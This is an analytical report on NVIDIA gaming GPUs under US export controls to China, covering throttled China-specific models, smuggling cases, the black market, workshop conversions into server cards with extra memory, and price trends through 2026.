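NVIDIA took a different approach with the RTX 5090 D, which it launched in January 2025 at $2,299, $300 more than the RTX 5090. TrendForce, a market research company, reported that gaming performance was unchanged but that the advertised AI speed fell from 3,352 to 2,375 TOPS, or 29 per cent. Halving the lower figure to remove the assumption about zeros, then multiplying by 4 bits, gives a TPP of 4,750, 1 per cent below the 4,800 limit. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* attributes the cut to that limit. The card has as many tensor cores as the RTX 5090, so NVIDIA must have slowed them down instead of disabling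 some.

NVIDIA could meet the limit without making the RTX 5090 D slower than the RTX 5090 at ordinary BF16 training. The RTX 5090's speed in BF16 with FP32 accumulation corresponds to a score of only 3,352, so NVIDIA needed to reduce only the faster modes. The advertised figure does not show whether it did this. If so, the RTX 5090 D trains in BF16 exactly as fast as the RTX 5090, which BIS restricts.

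### Why NVIDIA made the V2

The RTX 5090 D V2 replaced the RTX 5090 D in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* lists the same AI speed for both cards, so TPP cannot explain the change. The cards differ only in memory. NVIDIA disabled four of the sixteen memory channels in the V2, which reduced both capacity and bandwidth by a quarter.

Memory bandwidth was very probably the reason. In April 2025 the US government imposed new restrictions on chips for China, mainly affecting the H20, an accelerator that NVIDIA had designed for that market. investingLive, summarising a Financial Times report, gives the limits that Intel described to its Chinese customers. A chip needed a licence if it reached any of these figures:

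- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of bandwidth to other devices
- 1,700 GB/s for the two together

The RTX 5090 D has 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which exceeds the first limit and, even before adding PCIe bandwidth, the third. The V2 has 1,344 GB/s, or 1,472 GB/s with PCIe included, so it complies with all three. NVIDIA's professional card for China, the RTX PRO 6000D, also complies. Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China* puts its memory bandwidth at about 1,398 GB/s.

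The evidence is indirect. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* linked the V2 to the 1.4 TB/s limit before the card's release, but it relied on leaks, and NVIDIA had not confirmed that the older card was banned. The figures also come from press accounts of what companies told their customers. Even so, it is unlikely to be a coincidence that two NVIDIA products fall just below the same reported limit.

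The reported limits do not cover memory capacity, so NVIDIA could have kept all 32 GB and complied by running the memory about 22 per cent slower. Owners can often raise a card's memory speed again, so NVIDIA may have chosen to disable channels because that is more durable.

Воробьев (2026), in the Russian review *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, found the V2 about 5 per cent slower than the RTX 5090 in games at high resolutions and said that its limits matter mainly for AI.

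For training, the lower memory capacity probably matters more than the lower bandwidth. Even at the RTX 5090's full BF16 speed, the V2 would need only about 156 operations per byte to keep its processors busy, almost the same as an A100. But it can't hold a larger model than an RTX 4090 can. The lower bandwidth affects text generation more than training.

### Changes up to December 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious US rule of this period, would have extended licensing for advanced chips to most of the world, but it never took effect. The outgoing Biden administration published it in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally did so in November 2026.

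In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) relaxed its policy on chip exports to China. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, it began to consider licence applications that meet certain conditions case by case instead of presuming refusal. BIS gave the H200 as an example. The RTX 5090 is far below both thresholds, so it appears to qualify for case-by-case review too, but exporters still need a licence for it.

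Allowing H200 sales to China under licence weakens the case for restricting the RTX 5090. An H200 is nearly five times as fast in BF16 and has more than four times the memory, so a Chinese company that can get a licence for H200s has much less need for gaming cards. The restriction matters more to buyers who cannot meet the licence conditions.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in enforcement, but reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) cites lawyers who considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction.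 NVIDIA's 2023 filing supports their view, because it already described a licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent and named the RTX 4090 among the products concerned.

The largest recent change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign datacentres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. The bureau's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

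The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that sellers will divert them. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an outline by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that the rule restores the earlier licence requirements for countries already subject to export controls.

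BIS's summary of the November rule doesn't mention gaming cards or any change to the 4,800 threshold. If "advanced semiconductors" covers the same chips as before, it includes the RTX 5090 but not the V2. A foreign datacentre that rents many RTX 5090s to Chinese companies could then come under the new control. Ordinary sales in the five added countries would depend on whether the exception for non-datacentre chips extends to those countries. The 2023 version of the exception applied only to the country groups that BIS controlled at the time.

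Pressure on Chinese buyers was already growing before the rule came out. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that NVIDIA was requiring its cloud partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese, and that export-compliant cards were running short.

In October 2026, the US retailer Micro Center began asking RTX 5090 buyers for identification and a declaration that they would not export the card. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) reports that this follows federal advice on preventing diversion, although the law does not appear to require the declaration. Connor's *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* (2026) reports that US prosecutors accused the head of a California company that same month of smuggling over $300 million worth of NVIDIA servers to China,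 and that RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s also appear in the case.

### China's own restrictions

US export law restricts sellers, but Chinese law does not forbid owning the restricted cards. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus, found buyers, brokers and repair shops in China dealing in them as an ordinary business.

The Chinese government has nevertheless tried to reduce its country's dependence on NVIDIA. Gamers Nexus reports that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, called some US graphics products a security risk and demanded answers about possible backdoors. In 2025 China also told its largest technology companies not to buy NVIDIA chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that this may be the real reason the RTX PRO 6000D sold poorly, but it also points to competition from the RTX 5090, which was widely available through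 unofficial sellers at about half the price and ran AI models faster.

The Chinese government's pressure on companies to stop using NVIDIA chips has had limited success. In *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*, Mujtaba (June 2026) reported that Chinese companies were still using NVIDIA hardware and that black-market prices for products from the RTX 5090's generation had doubled, to as much as $1.1 million for a server. Lower supply could also have raised prices, but they would hardly have doubled if large buyers had obeyed the government and left the market.

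Sources disagree about whether China has banned the RTX 5090 D V2. Reports in 2026 said that it had, which would have closed the main legal route to a new high-end NVIDIA gaming card. Colorful, a Chinese company that makes graphics cards with NVIDIA's chips, denied this in June. *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports the denial and Colorful's launch of a new V2 model for overclocking.

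Colorful has an interest in reassuring its customers, but it would have had little reason to launch a new version of a card it could not sell in its main market. A complete ban therefore seems unlikely. Narrower measures, such as customs delays or instructions to particular companies, would fit both the reports and the denial.

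## Who buys gaming cards in bulk, and how many

Nobody has published a reliable count of the gaming cards that companies and laboratories have bought for AI. The documented amounts range from seven cards in a machine that a Vietnamese shop built for one customer to 12,000 planned for a datacentre. The manager of one Chinese factory described dismantling more than 4,000 in a month. Most of the known bulk buyers are in China. Very few have said they train models on the cards.

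Court and procurement records are the most reliable evidence, but they mention few purchases and cover the fewest cards. They identify particular models and sometimes the buyer. Anonymous traders and factory managers have described a trade in thousands of cards. The largest estimates come from photographs and videos, which seldom show who bought the cards and may sometimes be fake.

### The rush before the RTX 4090 ban

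The US restriction on the RTX 4090 took effect in November 2023, a month after BIS announced it, so sellers had time to move cards into China legally. TechPowerUp's *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* (2023) repeated reports that NVIDIA had sent a large stock of RTX 4090s and their AD102 dies to China in anticipation of the restriction. It suggested that these shipments might have contributed to a worldwide shortage, but did not say how many cards or dies were sent.

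That same month, a user of the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba posted photographs from a factory that was moving the dies and memory of RTX 4090s onto new boards, as Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* reported. One picture showed several hundred Palit cards, according to Wccftech, and others showed ASUS and Gigabyte models. These are retail brands, so the factory was buying finished gaming cards. The photographs are good evidence of bulk buying, but they don't show how quickly the factory used its stock. Wccftech put the price of an RTX 4090 at close to $10,000 at the time.

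The best figures for this period come from a Financial Times report, which TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024) dates to 10 January 2024. The newspaper reported that factories and workshops were dismantling thousands of NVIDIA gaming cards every month. Its sources were two factory managers and two chip buyers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*. One manager's factory processed about 1,000 cards in November and more than 4,000 in December. According to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*, the main customers were public enterprises and small AI laboratories that had not stockpiled enough accelerators before the October restrictions.

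The December figure depends on one anonymous manager, who had a business to promote, but it is plausible because the other sources described the same trade and the photographs show stocks of about the right size. It can't be used to calculate an annual total, because the factory's busiest known month came just after the ban, when it could still use cards imported legally. If all 4,000 cards were RTX 4090s, they had about as much BF16 computing power as 670 H100s.

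The managers were also buying batches of the RTX 4090 D to find out whether it was worth converting. The card should be only 11 per cent slower than the RTX 4090 in training, so the Financial Times was probably too pessimistic in thinking that NVIDIA's changes might make it too weak to train large language models.

Chinese datacentres evidently bought the RTX 4090 D. 3DTested's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports that datacentres with too much capacity were refurbishing and selling these cards, with 48 GB versions priced at up to $5,500. Resale makes the trade harder to measure, since the same card can appear in two sellers' figures.

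### RTX 5090s in Chinese workshops

A 2025 video showed a Chinese plant converting RTX 5090s into server cards. It was circulating on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, according to TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards*. Khan wrote in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI* that the plant had "probably transformed thousands" of cards. This guess was reasonable because machines did almost all the work, and few businesses would set up an automated line for a few hundred cards.

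Another video, leaked in October 2026, appears to show a workshop converting retail cards (Kicevski, *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks*, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimated that Chinese workshops were converting thousands of cards a day, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), which warns that the estimate relies on leaked footage.

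Workshops are very unlikely to have kept up that rate for long. Even 2,000 cards a day would be 730,000 a year, costing over $6 billion at $8,500 each, the lowest price in the same summary for a custom RTX 5090. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 280,000 AI chips smuggled into China in all of 2025. NVIDIA had also reportedly stopped making the RTX 5090, and American shops had almost none left. Workshops could still have reached thousands of cards a day for a short time by using existing stock.

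The evidence that demand was growing is better. In June 2026 Mujtaba quoted a Financial Times report in which several Chinese chip traders said that customers were increasingly buying gaming processors that workshops could modify for AI. The traders had no obvious reason to invent this, though they gave no quantities. TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090* reported that JD, a large Chinese retailer, had briefly advertised the card in May 2026. The listing suggests that some sellers saw little need to hide, though it doesn't prove that JD sold any cards.

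### Universities and datacentres

Chinese public institutions publish many of their tenders and contracts, which sometimes specify the card. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The average price was about $30,000, roughly that of an H100, so most of the chips were probably accelerators.

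Only one of the four examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) includes gaming cards. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for ten RTX 4090s and two A800 accelerators to control a container terminal remotely. It had not yet awarded the contract. The purpose suggests the hardware would be used more for running models than for training them.

C4ADS says its figures are almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the documents name, and buyers often include restricted chips in much larger orders. It also counted only restricted chips, so the total leaves out any RTX 4090 Ds that universities bought. The group separately identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. It gave no separate figure for gaming cards in those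 shipments either.

Tsinghua University in Beijing is a clearer case. WireScreen, which analyses data on Chinese businesses, found that the university awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026. The procurement records mention training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and inference (running a finished model). Researchers at Tsinghua trained Puro-2B on RTX 5090s, so the university has used this type of card for training, though not necessarily the ones bought under these contracts.

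The largest planned purchase is in Urumqi, in the far west of China. A news report on LexisNexis describes a tender by the company Urumqi Jiangsuan for a computing centre with 12,000 RTX 4090s, more than 8,000 H200s and 4,500 servers with Huawei accelerators. The RTX 4090s would supply about a fifth of the BF16 computing power of the centre's NVIDIA chips. A buyer expecting 8,000 H200s would have little reason to train large models on gaming cards, so the RTX 4090s may have been for inference or graphics. The tender does not show that the company obtained any of the chips.

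### Smugglers and prosecutions

American prosecutors have mentioned gaming cards in only a few of their smuggling cases. In August 2025 US authorities arrested two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company. In *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the Justice Department accuses them of sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without licences between October 2022 and July 2025. According to the complaint, the company's declared customers were in Southeast Asia, but its payments came from Hong Kong and China.

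The department's announcement did not name the chips, but it described one as "designed specifically for AI applications", which fits the H100 and not a gaming card. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that the pair were also accused of illegally shipping RTX 4090s made by PNY. She wrote that the company had bought more than 200 H100s from the server maker Super Micro, but gave no figure for the gaming cards. Exporters did not need a licence for the RTX 4090 until November 2023, so the charge can concern only later shipments. No court had ruled on the allegations when the pair were arrested.

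The other known case, from October 2026, is against the head of another California company and involves RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s as well as more than $300 million worth of servers. Prosecutors more often focus on accelerators. A Texas company and its owner, for example, pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Smugglers have a reason to prefer accelerators, since one H100 has cost as much as fifteen RTX 4090s. Investigators may also find a large shipment of servers easier to trace than gaming cards bought from many shops.

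Gaming cards are largely missing from estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but its tables of known cases list only accelerators. For ALX Solutions, it counts about 1,600 H100s and no RTX 4090s.

In a 2025 investigation, the hardware reviewers at Gamers Nexus found small traders whom prosecutors might never notice. They spoke to a Chinese citizen living in the United States who bought graphics cards, removed the GPUs and sent them to Chinese companies, in breach of US law. One of their viewers met another seller, who drove around several western states with GPU testing equipment in the car. Neither trader is likely to have handled thousands of cards alone, but many such traders together could handle that many.

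Gamers Nexus values the Chinese black market in AI GPUs, including both accelerators and gaming cards, at billions of dollars a year. Not every restricted chip in the region was smuggled, however. In Hong Kong, the reviewers found a pile of GPUs that the US now restricts, and a professor they met insisted the cards had been "legally obtained".

### Buyers outside China

Bulk buyers elsewhere can usually get the cards legally, so they do not appear in criminal cases. A few have become known because a shop or supplier publicised the sale. In Vietnam, the computer shop Nguyễn Công PC built a machine with seven RTX 5090s for one customer. Tom's Hardware's *Seven RTX 5090 GPUs power AI server worth over $30,000* reports that it had a total of 224 GB of video memory and drew over 4,000 watts. According to TechPowerUp, the shop labelled the machine "Training AI", and an employee thanked the Vietnamese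 branch of Gigabyte, the cards' manufacturer, for supplying them. HotHardware's *Warning* describes photographs of an AI farm in Vietnam with many more RTX 5090s, some in large specialised machines and others in pairs.

Claims of much larger purchases spread in September 2026. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported on 14 September that the cards were going into AI servers instead of gaming PCs. In *В Сеть попали фотографии сотен GeForce RTX 5090 на палетах*, a report on the Russian site iXBT, MPAK (2026) described photographs of hundreds of cards on pallets but acknowledged that the number sold this way was unknown. Three days later, Amir (2026) warned in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* that the photographs might be AI-generated. They are therefore poor evidence of bulk buying by server builders, though it may well have been happening.

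The export declaration that the American retailer Micro Center was requiring from RTX 5090 buyers by October became public when a customer at the company's shop in Tustin, California, posted the form online. 凤凰网's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, lists what Micro Center wanted to know:

- the buyer's full legal name, address, telephone number and email address, with official photo identification
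- the name of the person who would use the card, if that was someone else
- in that case, also where the card would be installed and what it was for

The customer in Tustin had bought a complete PC, so Micro Center evidently applied the rule to more than loose cards. But Micro Center did not record the card's serial number on the form, so investigators who later found the card in a Chinese server could not use the form alone to identify the buyer. The declaration probably deters casual resellers more than organised smugglers, who can recruit other people to buy for them.

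### Prices

The price of an RTX 5090 more than quadrupled between its launch in January 2025 and October 2026. The figures below are asking prices, and some buyers may have paid less. They come partly from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* and *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026), and Lilly's *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (2026).

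| Date | What the price covers | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US launch price | $1,999 | TweakTown |
| 17 May 2026 | One Gigabyte model in the US | $3,800 | TweakTown |
| 1 September 2026 | Cheapest card in the US | $5,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| 11 September 2026 | Cheapest card in Germany | Over €5,200 | TweakTown |
| Mid-September 2026 | Highest price from US resellers | $9,500 | Tom's Hardware |
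| 10 October 2026 | Market price | Over $8,000 | Lilly |
| 24 October 2026 | Cheapest custom card | $8,500 | Fox and Lion |

AI buyers only partly explain the price rise. Rocky (2026), in *Unbelievable! Now there's a strange sight where a complete RTX 5090 PC*, blamed expensive memory chips and found that a whole PC with an RTX 5090 could cost less than the card alone. Supply may also have collapsed. Lilly reported rumours that NVIDIA was ending production to save its GB202 dies for professional cards, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* gave a similar account. The move would make commercial sense, because the RTX PRO 6000 uses the same die and was selling for up to $13,250 in the United States by June. If the rumours are true, the price could have risen steeply even if AI companies bought no more cards than before.

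Higher prices also weaken the main reason to train on gaming cards. At its launch price, an RTX 5090 offered about three times as much BF16 arithmetic per dollar as an H100 at $30,000. That advantage disappears once the card costs about $6,350. Buyers who paid $8,500 in October therefore probably could not get accelerators, needed only a few cards, or wanted the gaming cards for something other than BF16 training.

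### How much of the demand is for training

Most reports of bulk buying give the purpose only as "AI", so the share of cards used for training models is unknown. Most confirmed cases of training come from research papers. Besides the Tsinghua team, Schultheis and Alistarh, at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, trained on RTX 4090s while developing LLMQ. The Vietnamese shop's seven-card machine is probably another case, judging by its label. Together these cases account for a tiny part of the trade the factory managers described.

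Inference is probably the larger use. Training a large model requires fast links between cards, but a model that fits on one card can run without exchanging data with any other. AI Business notes that the Financial Times raised the problem of slow links in its 2024 account, and also doubted that gaming chips could handle the high-precision calculations that large language models need. That doubt was exaggerated, since gaming cards can accumulate in FP32, though only at half speed. Still, a small laboratory with converted cards in early 2024 would have found inference much easier than training.

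A company that rents out RTX 4090s on a marketplace such as Vast.ai does not know whether its customers are using them to train a model, run one or render a film, and the same card can do all three in a week. Even a complete list of buyers and their stated purposes would therefore not be enough to determine how many cards were available for training. An owner who bought a server for inference can also start training on it by installing different software.

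## How a gaming card is rebuilt for a server

Workshops make two changes to gaming cards. They install a thinner cooler, usually on a new circuit board, so that eight cards fit in one server. They may also add video memory, usually doubling it, so that each card can hold a larger model. The RTX 5090s that workshops convert in bulk generally get only the first change, while a 48 GB RTX 4090 has had both. Neither change makes the GPU calculate faster.

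### Fitting eight cards into a server

Manufacturers design retail coolers for a PC with one graphics card. Some RTX 4090s take up four expansion slots, according to Tom's Hardware, and RTX 5090s often take up three or four. Slots are 0.8 inches apart, so eight three-slot cards side by side would be 19.2 inches wide, slightly wider than a standard 19-inch server rack, while eight two-slot cards would be 12.8 inches wide.

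Airflow is another reason to replace the cooler. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026), a Polish report on the conversion footage from October, explains that ordinary RTX 5090 coolers release most of their heat inside the case. In a full server, each card would then draw in air already warmed by its neighbours, and eight RTX 5090s at full power give off 4,600 watts of heat. A blower card has a radial fan that pushes the hot air out of the back instead. The footage also shows workers dismantling NVIDIA's own Founders Edition RTX 5090s, which are already only two slots thick, which suggests that thickness isn't the only problem.

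A drawback of blowers is their very small heat sink, as heise online's *RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell* points out. NVIDIA limits its own blower version of the RTX PRO 6000, called the Max-Q, to 300 watts, half the power of the standard version. A converted RTX 5090 running at its full 575 watts puts nearly twice as much heat through the same type of cooler. Operators can set a lower power limit and may not lose much speed. On paper, the Max-Q keeps 87 per cent of the standard card's BF16 speed.

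Some blower cards come straight from a manufacturer. Manli, MSI and AFOX all made blower RTX 4090s, and Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090 blower GPU sells for $5,999 at U.S. retailer* describes an AFOX blower RTX 5090. The same article says NVIDIA reportedly discouraged its partners from making blower RTX 3090s, which would fit its interest in protecting sales of professional cards.

TechPowerUp described photographs from Goofish, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, of many unbranded "RTX 5090 32G D7 Turbo" cards. Some of the boxes behind them had RTX 4090 or RTX 4070 labels. The photographs can't show whether the dies came from retail cards or from earlier in the supply chain.

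### Moving the die and memory

The main steps are the same across the published accounts. Workers take off the retail cooler, then unsolder the GPU and the memory chips from the board. They solder these onto a new board designed for servers and fit a two-slot blower cooler. A card with extra memory also needs modified firmware.

A workshop has good reason to test each card before dismantling it, since a faulty die would waste the labour and the new board. It needs to test the card again after rebuilding it, because the heat of soldering can damage chips and a bad joint can leave part of the memory unusable. Public accounts describe the soldering in much more detail than the testing.

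Moving the die takes the most skill. A grid of tiny solder balls connects it to the board, and the technician has to replace them before attaching the die to another board. Experienced technicians seem to find this routine. Gamers Nexus met one in China who thought it was nothing special, and a reader's comment on 3DTested says the Gamers Nexus film shows a Hong Kong shop upgrading an RTX 4090 to 48 GB in two hours.

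Tom's Hardware reports that VIK-on, a Russian technician, turned an MSI RTX 4090 into a 48 GB card using a Chinese kit, which consisted of a blower cooler and a board with most of the small components already in place. VIK-on moved the GPU die and twelve memory chips from the MSI card and took twelve more chips from broken cards. According to HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB*, VIK-on also said that Chinese workshops get around sanctions by shipping cards without their GPU and memory chips and installing them later.

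Factories have no use for the original boards and coolers, which sometimes sell second-hand for less than $50. Gamers Nexus found independent repair shops that salvage chips from the dead boards of restricted cards and use them to build cards with more memory than NVIDIA's own versions.

### Why doubling the memory needs a new board

Workshops can give a card more memory by using chips that hold more or by using more chips. The RTX 4090's GDDR6X memory chips hold 2 GB each, and 4 GB versions do not exist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2X VRAM for AI workloads*. A 48 GB card therefore needs 24 chips, twice as many as the retail board can hold, so workshops use a new board with clamshell memory.

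The bandwidth stays at 1,008 GB/s because the extra chips share the die's existing data wires. Larger chips would not add any wires either. The number of operations per second also stays the same, because it depends on the die, which the workshop has moved but not changed.

The extra memory lets the same number of cards train a larger model. At 16 bytes per parameter, eight ordinary 24 GB RTX 4090s can hold the weights, gradients and optimiser state of a 12-billion-parameter model, if software divides them evenly and leaves no room for activations. On the same assumptions, eight 48 GB cards can hold a 24-billion-parameter model.

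When generating text, a 48 GB card can run a model twice as large as a 24 GB card can, but at half the speed. To produce one token for one user, the GPU has to read every weight once. It can do this at most 42 times per second with a model that fills 24 GB, and at most 21 times with one that fills 48 GB.

The RTX 5090's newer GDDR7 memory gives workshops more options because it comes in 2 GB and 3 GB chips. The card has sixteen memory positions. 3 GB chips on one face would give 48 GB, 2 GB chips on both faces would give 64 GB, and 3 GB chips on both faces would give 96 GB.

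| Card | Memory as sold | Memory after conversion | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 GB (11 × 1 GB) | 22 GB | 2 GB chips |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 GB (11 × 1 GB) | 44 GB | 2 GB chips on both faces |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB (24 × 1 GB, both faces) | 48 GB | 2 GB chips |
| RTX 4080 Super | 16 GB (8 × 2 GB) | 32 GB | Chips on both faces |
| RTX 4090 and 4090 D | 24 GB (12 × 2 GB) | 48 GB | Chips on both faces |
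| RTX 5080 | 16 GB (8 × 2 GB) | 32 GB | Chips on both faces |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB (16 × 2 GB) | 96 GB (unproven) | 3 GB chips on both faces |

### The modified models

The RTX 2080 Ti, from 2018, was among the easiest cards to upgrade. Memory chips with twice the capacity fitted the same positions, so a 22 GB version did not need a new board. Club386's *Chinese brand Fengpo launches RTX 3080 20GB card* reports that Fengpo also reused the existing board, doubling the RTX 3080's 10 GB by filling memory positions that the manufacturer had left empty.

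Late in 2023, Chinese factories began turning RTX 3090s into blower cards. Harper explained in *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators* that the card has as much memory as an RTX 4090, which matters more than speed for some AI models. Harper also wrote that the US had banned exports of the card to China, but this seems to be a mistake. The RTX 3090 performs 142 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,270, less than half the threshold for gaming cards. Factories may have turned to it because they could still import it legally.

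The 48 GB RTX 4090 D and the 32 GB RTX 4080 Super became known outside China in August 2024. A customer of AutoDL, a Chinese company that rents out servers, noticed that some of the company's cards had twice the normal memory. Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super* reproduces the customer's log files, which show 48,639 MB and 32,358 MB of memory, and says the cards had been on the Chinese market since June. Exporters could send the original versions of both cards to China without a licence.

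AutoDL was renting out the 32 GB card for as little as $0.03 an hour, which was probably a promotional price because it would barely pay for the electricity. A company that rents cards to the public needs them to work reliably with ordinary software, so the rental is better evidence that the card works than a photograph of one on a workbench.

Workshops have since moved on to the RTX 5080. According to OC3D's *32GB RTX 5080*, a Chinese technician claimed to have doubled its memory to 32 GB and fitted blower coolers. The site adds that each of these cards uses another 16 GB of GDDR7 while memory is scarce. TechSpot reports that blower versions of cheaper cards, from the RTX 5060 Ti to the RTX 5070 Ti, are also popular. These have 16 GB each, so buyers evidently want blower cards for smaller models too.

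### What the conversions cost

VIK-on's kit cost about $142 in China in 2025. Memory chips cost $24 each, so a workshop that had to buy all twelve extra chips would pay about $430 for the parts, or about $18 per gigabyte added.

Finished 48 GB RTX 4090s sold for around $3,320. Tom's Hardware calculated that people who did the work themselves could save 39 per cent if they had bought an RTX 4090 at its launch price of $1,599. In China the card already cost over $2,700 in November 2023. Starting from $2,700, the saving is only 6 per cent, before counting labour and failed attempts.

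The table compares the prices of converted and blower cards with those of standard and professional cards. The later prices for professional cards come from Parvez's *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers* (2026) and TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*.

| Date | Card | Memory | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | RTX 4090 D, standard | 24 GB | $1,815 | Tom's Hardware |
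| August 2024 | RTX 4090 D, converted | 48 GB | $2,500 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2025 | RTX 4090, converted | 48 GB | $3,320 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2025 | RTX PRO 6000, at launch | 96 GB | $8,435 to $8,565 | TechPowerUp |
| May 2026 | RTX 5090, blower | 32 GB | 35,999 yuan | TweakTown |
| May 2026 | RTX PRO 6000, desktop version | 96 GB | 76,999 yuan | TweakTown |
| September 2026 | RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | $16,000 | Parvez |
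| November 2026 | RTX PRO 5500 | 84 GB | $17,999 | TechRadar |

A converted card is a cheap way to get memory, but not necessarily BF16 arithmetic. The RTX 6000 Ada, NVIDIA's own 48 GB card with the RTX 4090's die, launched at about $6,800, roughly twice the price of a converted RTX 4090. But it is 2.2 times as fast as the converted card in BF16 with FP32 accumulation, so it offers slightly more training speed per dollar. Chinese buyers could not simply choose it, because exporters needed a licence to send it to China.

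In May 2026 the Chinese retailer JD briefly listed a blower RTX 5090 and the professional RTX PRO 6000. The RTX PRO 6000 cost 2.1 times as much but had 2.4 times the BF16 speed and three times the memory, so it was the better buy for training for anyone who could afford it. The RTX 5090 still made sense for a buyer on a smaller budget, or for running finished models in 4-bit arithmetic, where the professional card is only 1.2 times as fast.

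The incentive to add memory has kept growing. The RTX PRO 5500 has the same number of working units as the RTX 5090 and 52 GB more memory, but it costs $16,000 more than the 5090 did at launch, or over $300 per extra gigabyte. GDDR7 chips cost a workshop more than the $24 GDDR6X chips of 2025, but probably far less than $300 per gigabyte.

### The 96 GB "RTX 5090"

In September 2026, Shenzhen Suqiao Intelligent Technology listed an RTX 5090 with 96 GB of memory on Alibaba for $3,888. If the offer was real, the card cost less than a quarter as much as an RTX PRO 6000 with the same memory. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* noted that the seller had over ten years' experience in the business and that such a card was technically plausible.

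The design of a 96 GB RTX 5090 would be fairly simple. In *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае*, Dexter (2026) suggested that the card would have 32 memory chips of 3 GB each on a special two-sided board, with a GB202 die that the seller had bought separately or taken from an ordinary RTX 5090. The RTX PRO 6000 already combines that die with 96 GB, so the die's memory controllers can handle that capacity.

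The price is much harder to believe. Gerke wrote in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*, on the German site Hardwareluxx, that both the price and the specifications raised questions. TweakTown reported that the cheapest ordinary RTX 5090 in the United States cost more than $5,000 that month. A workshop would have had to buy such a card, add a new board and 32 larger memory chips, and sell the result for at least $1,100 less than the original card cost. It could do that only with a very cheap source of dies. More likely, the seller set the price to attract enquiries, or the offer was a scam.

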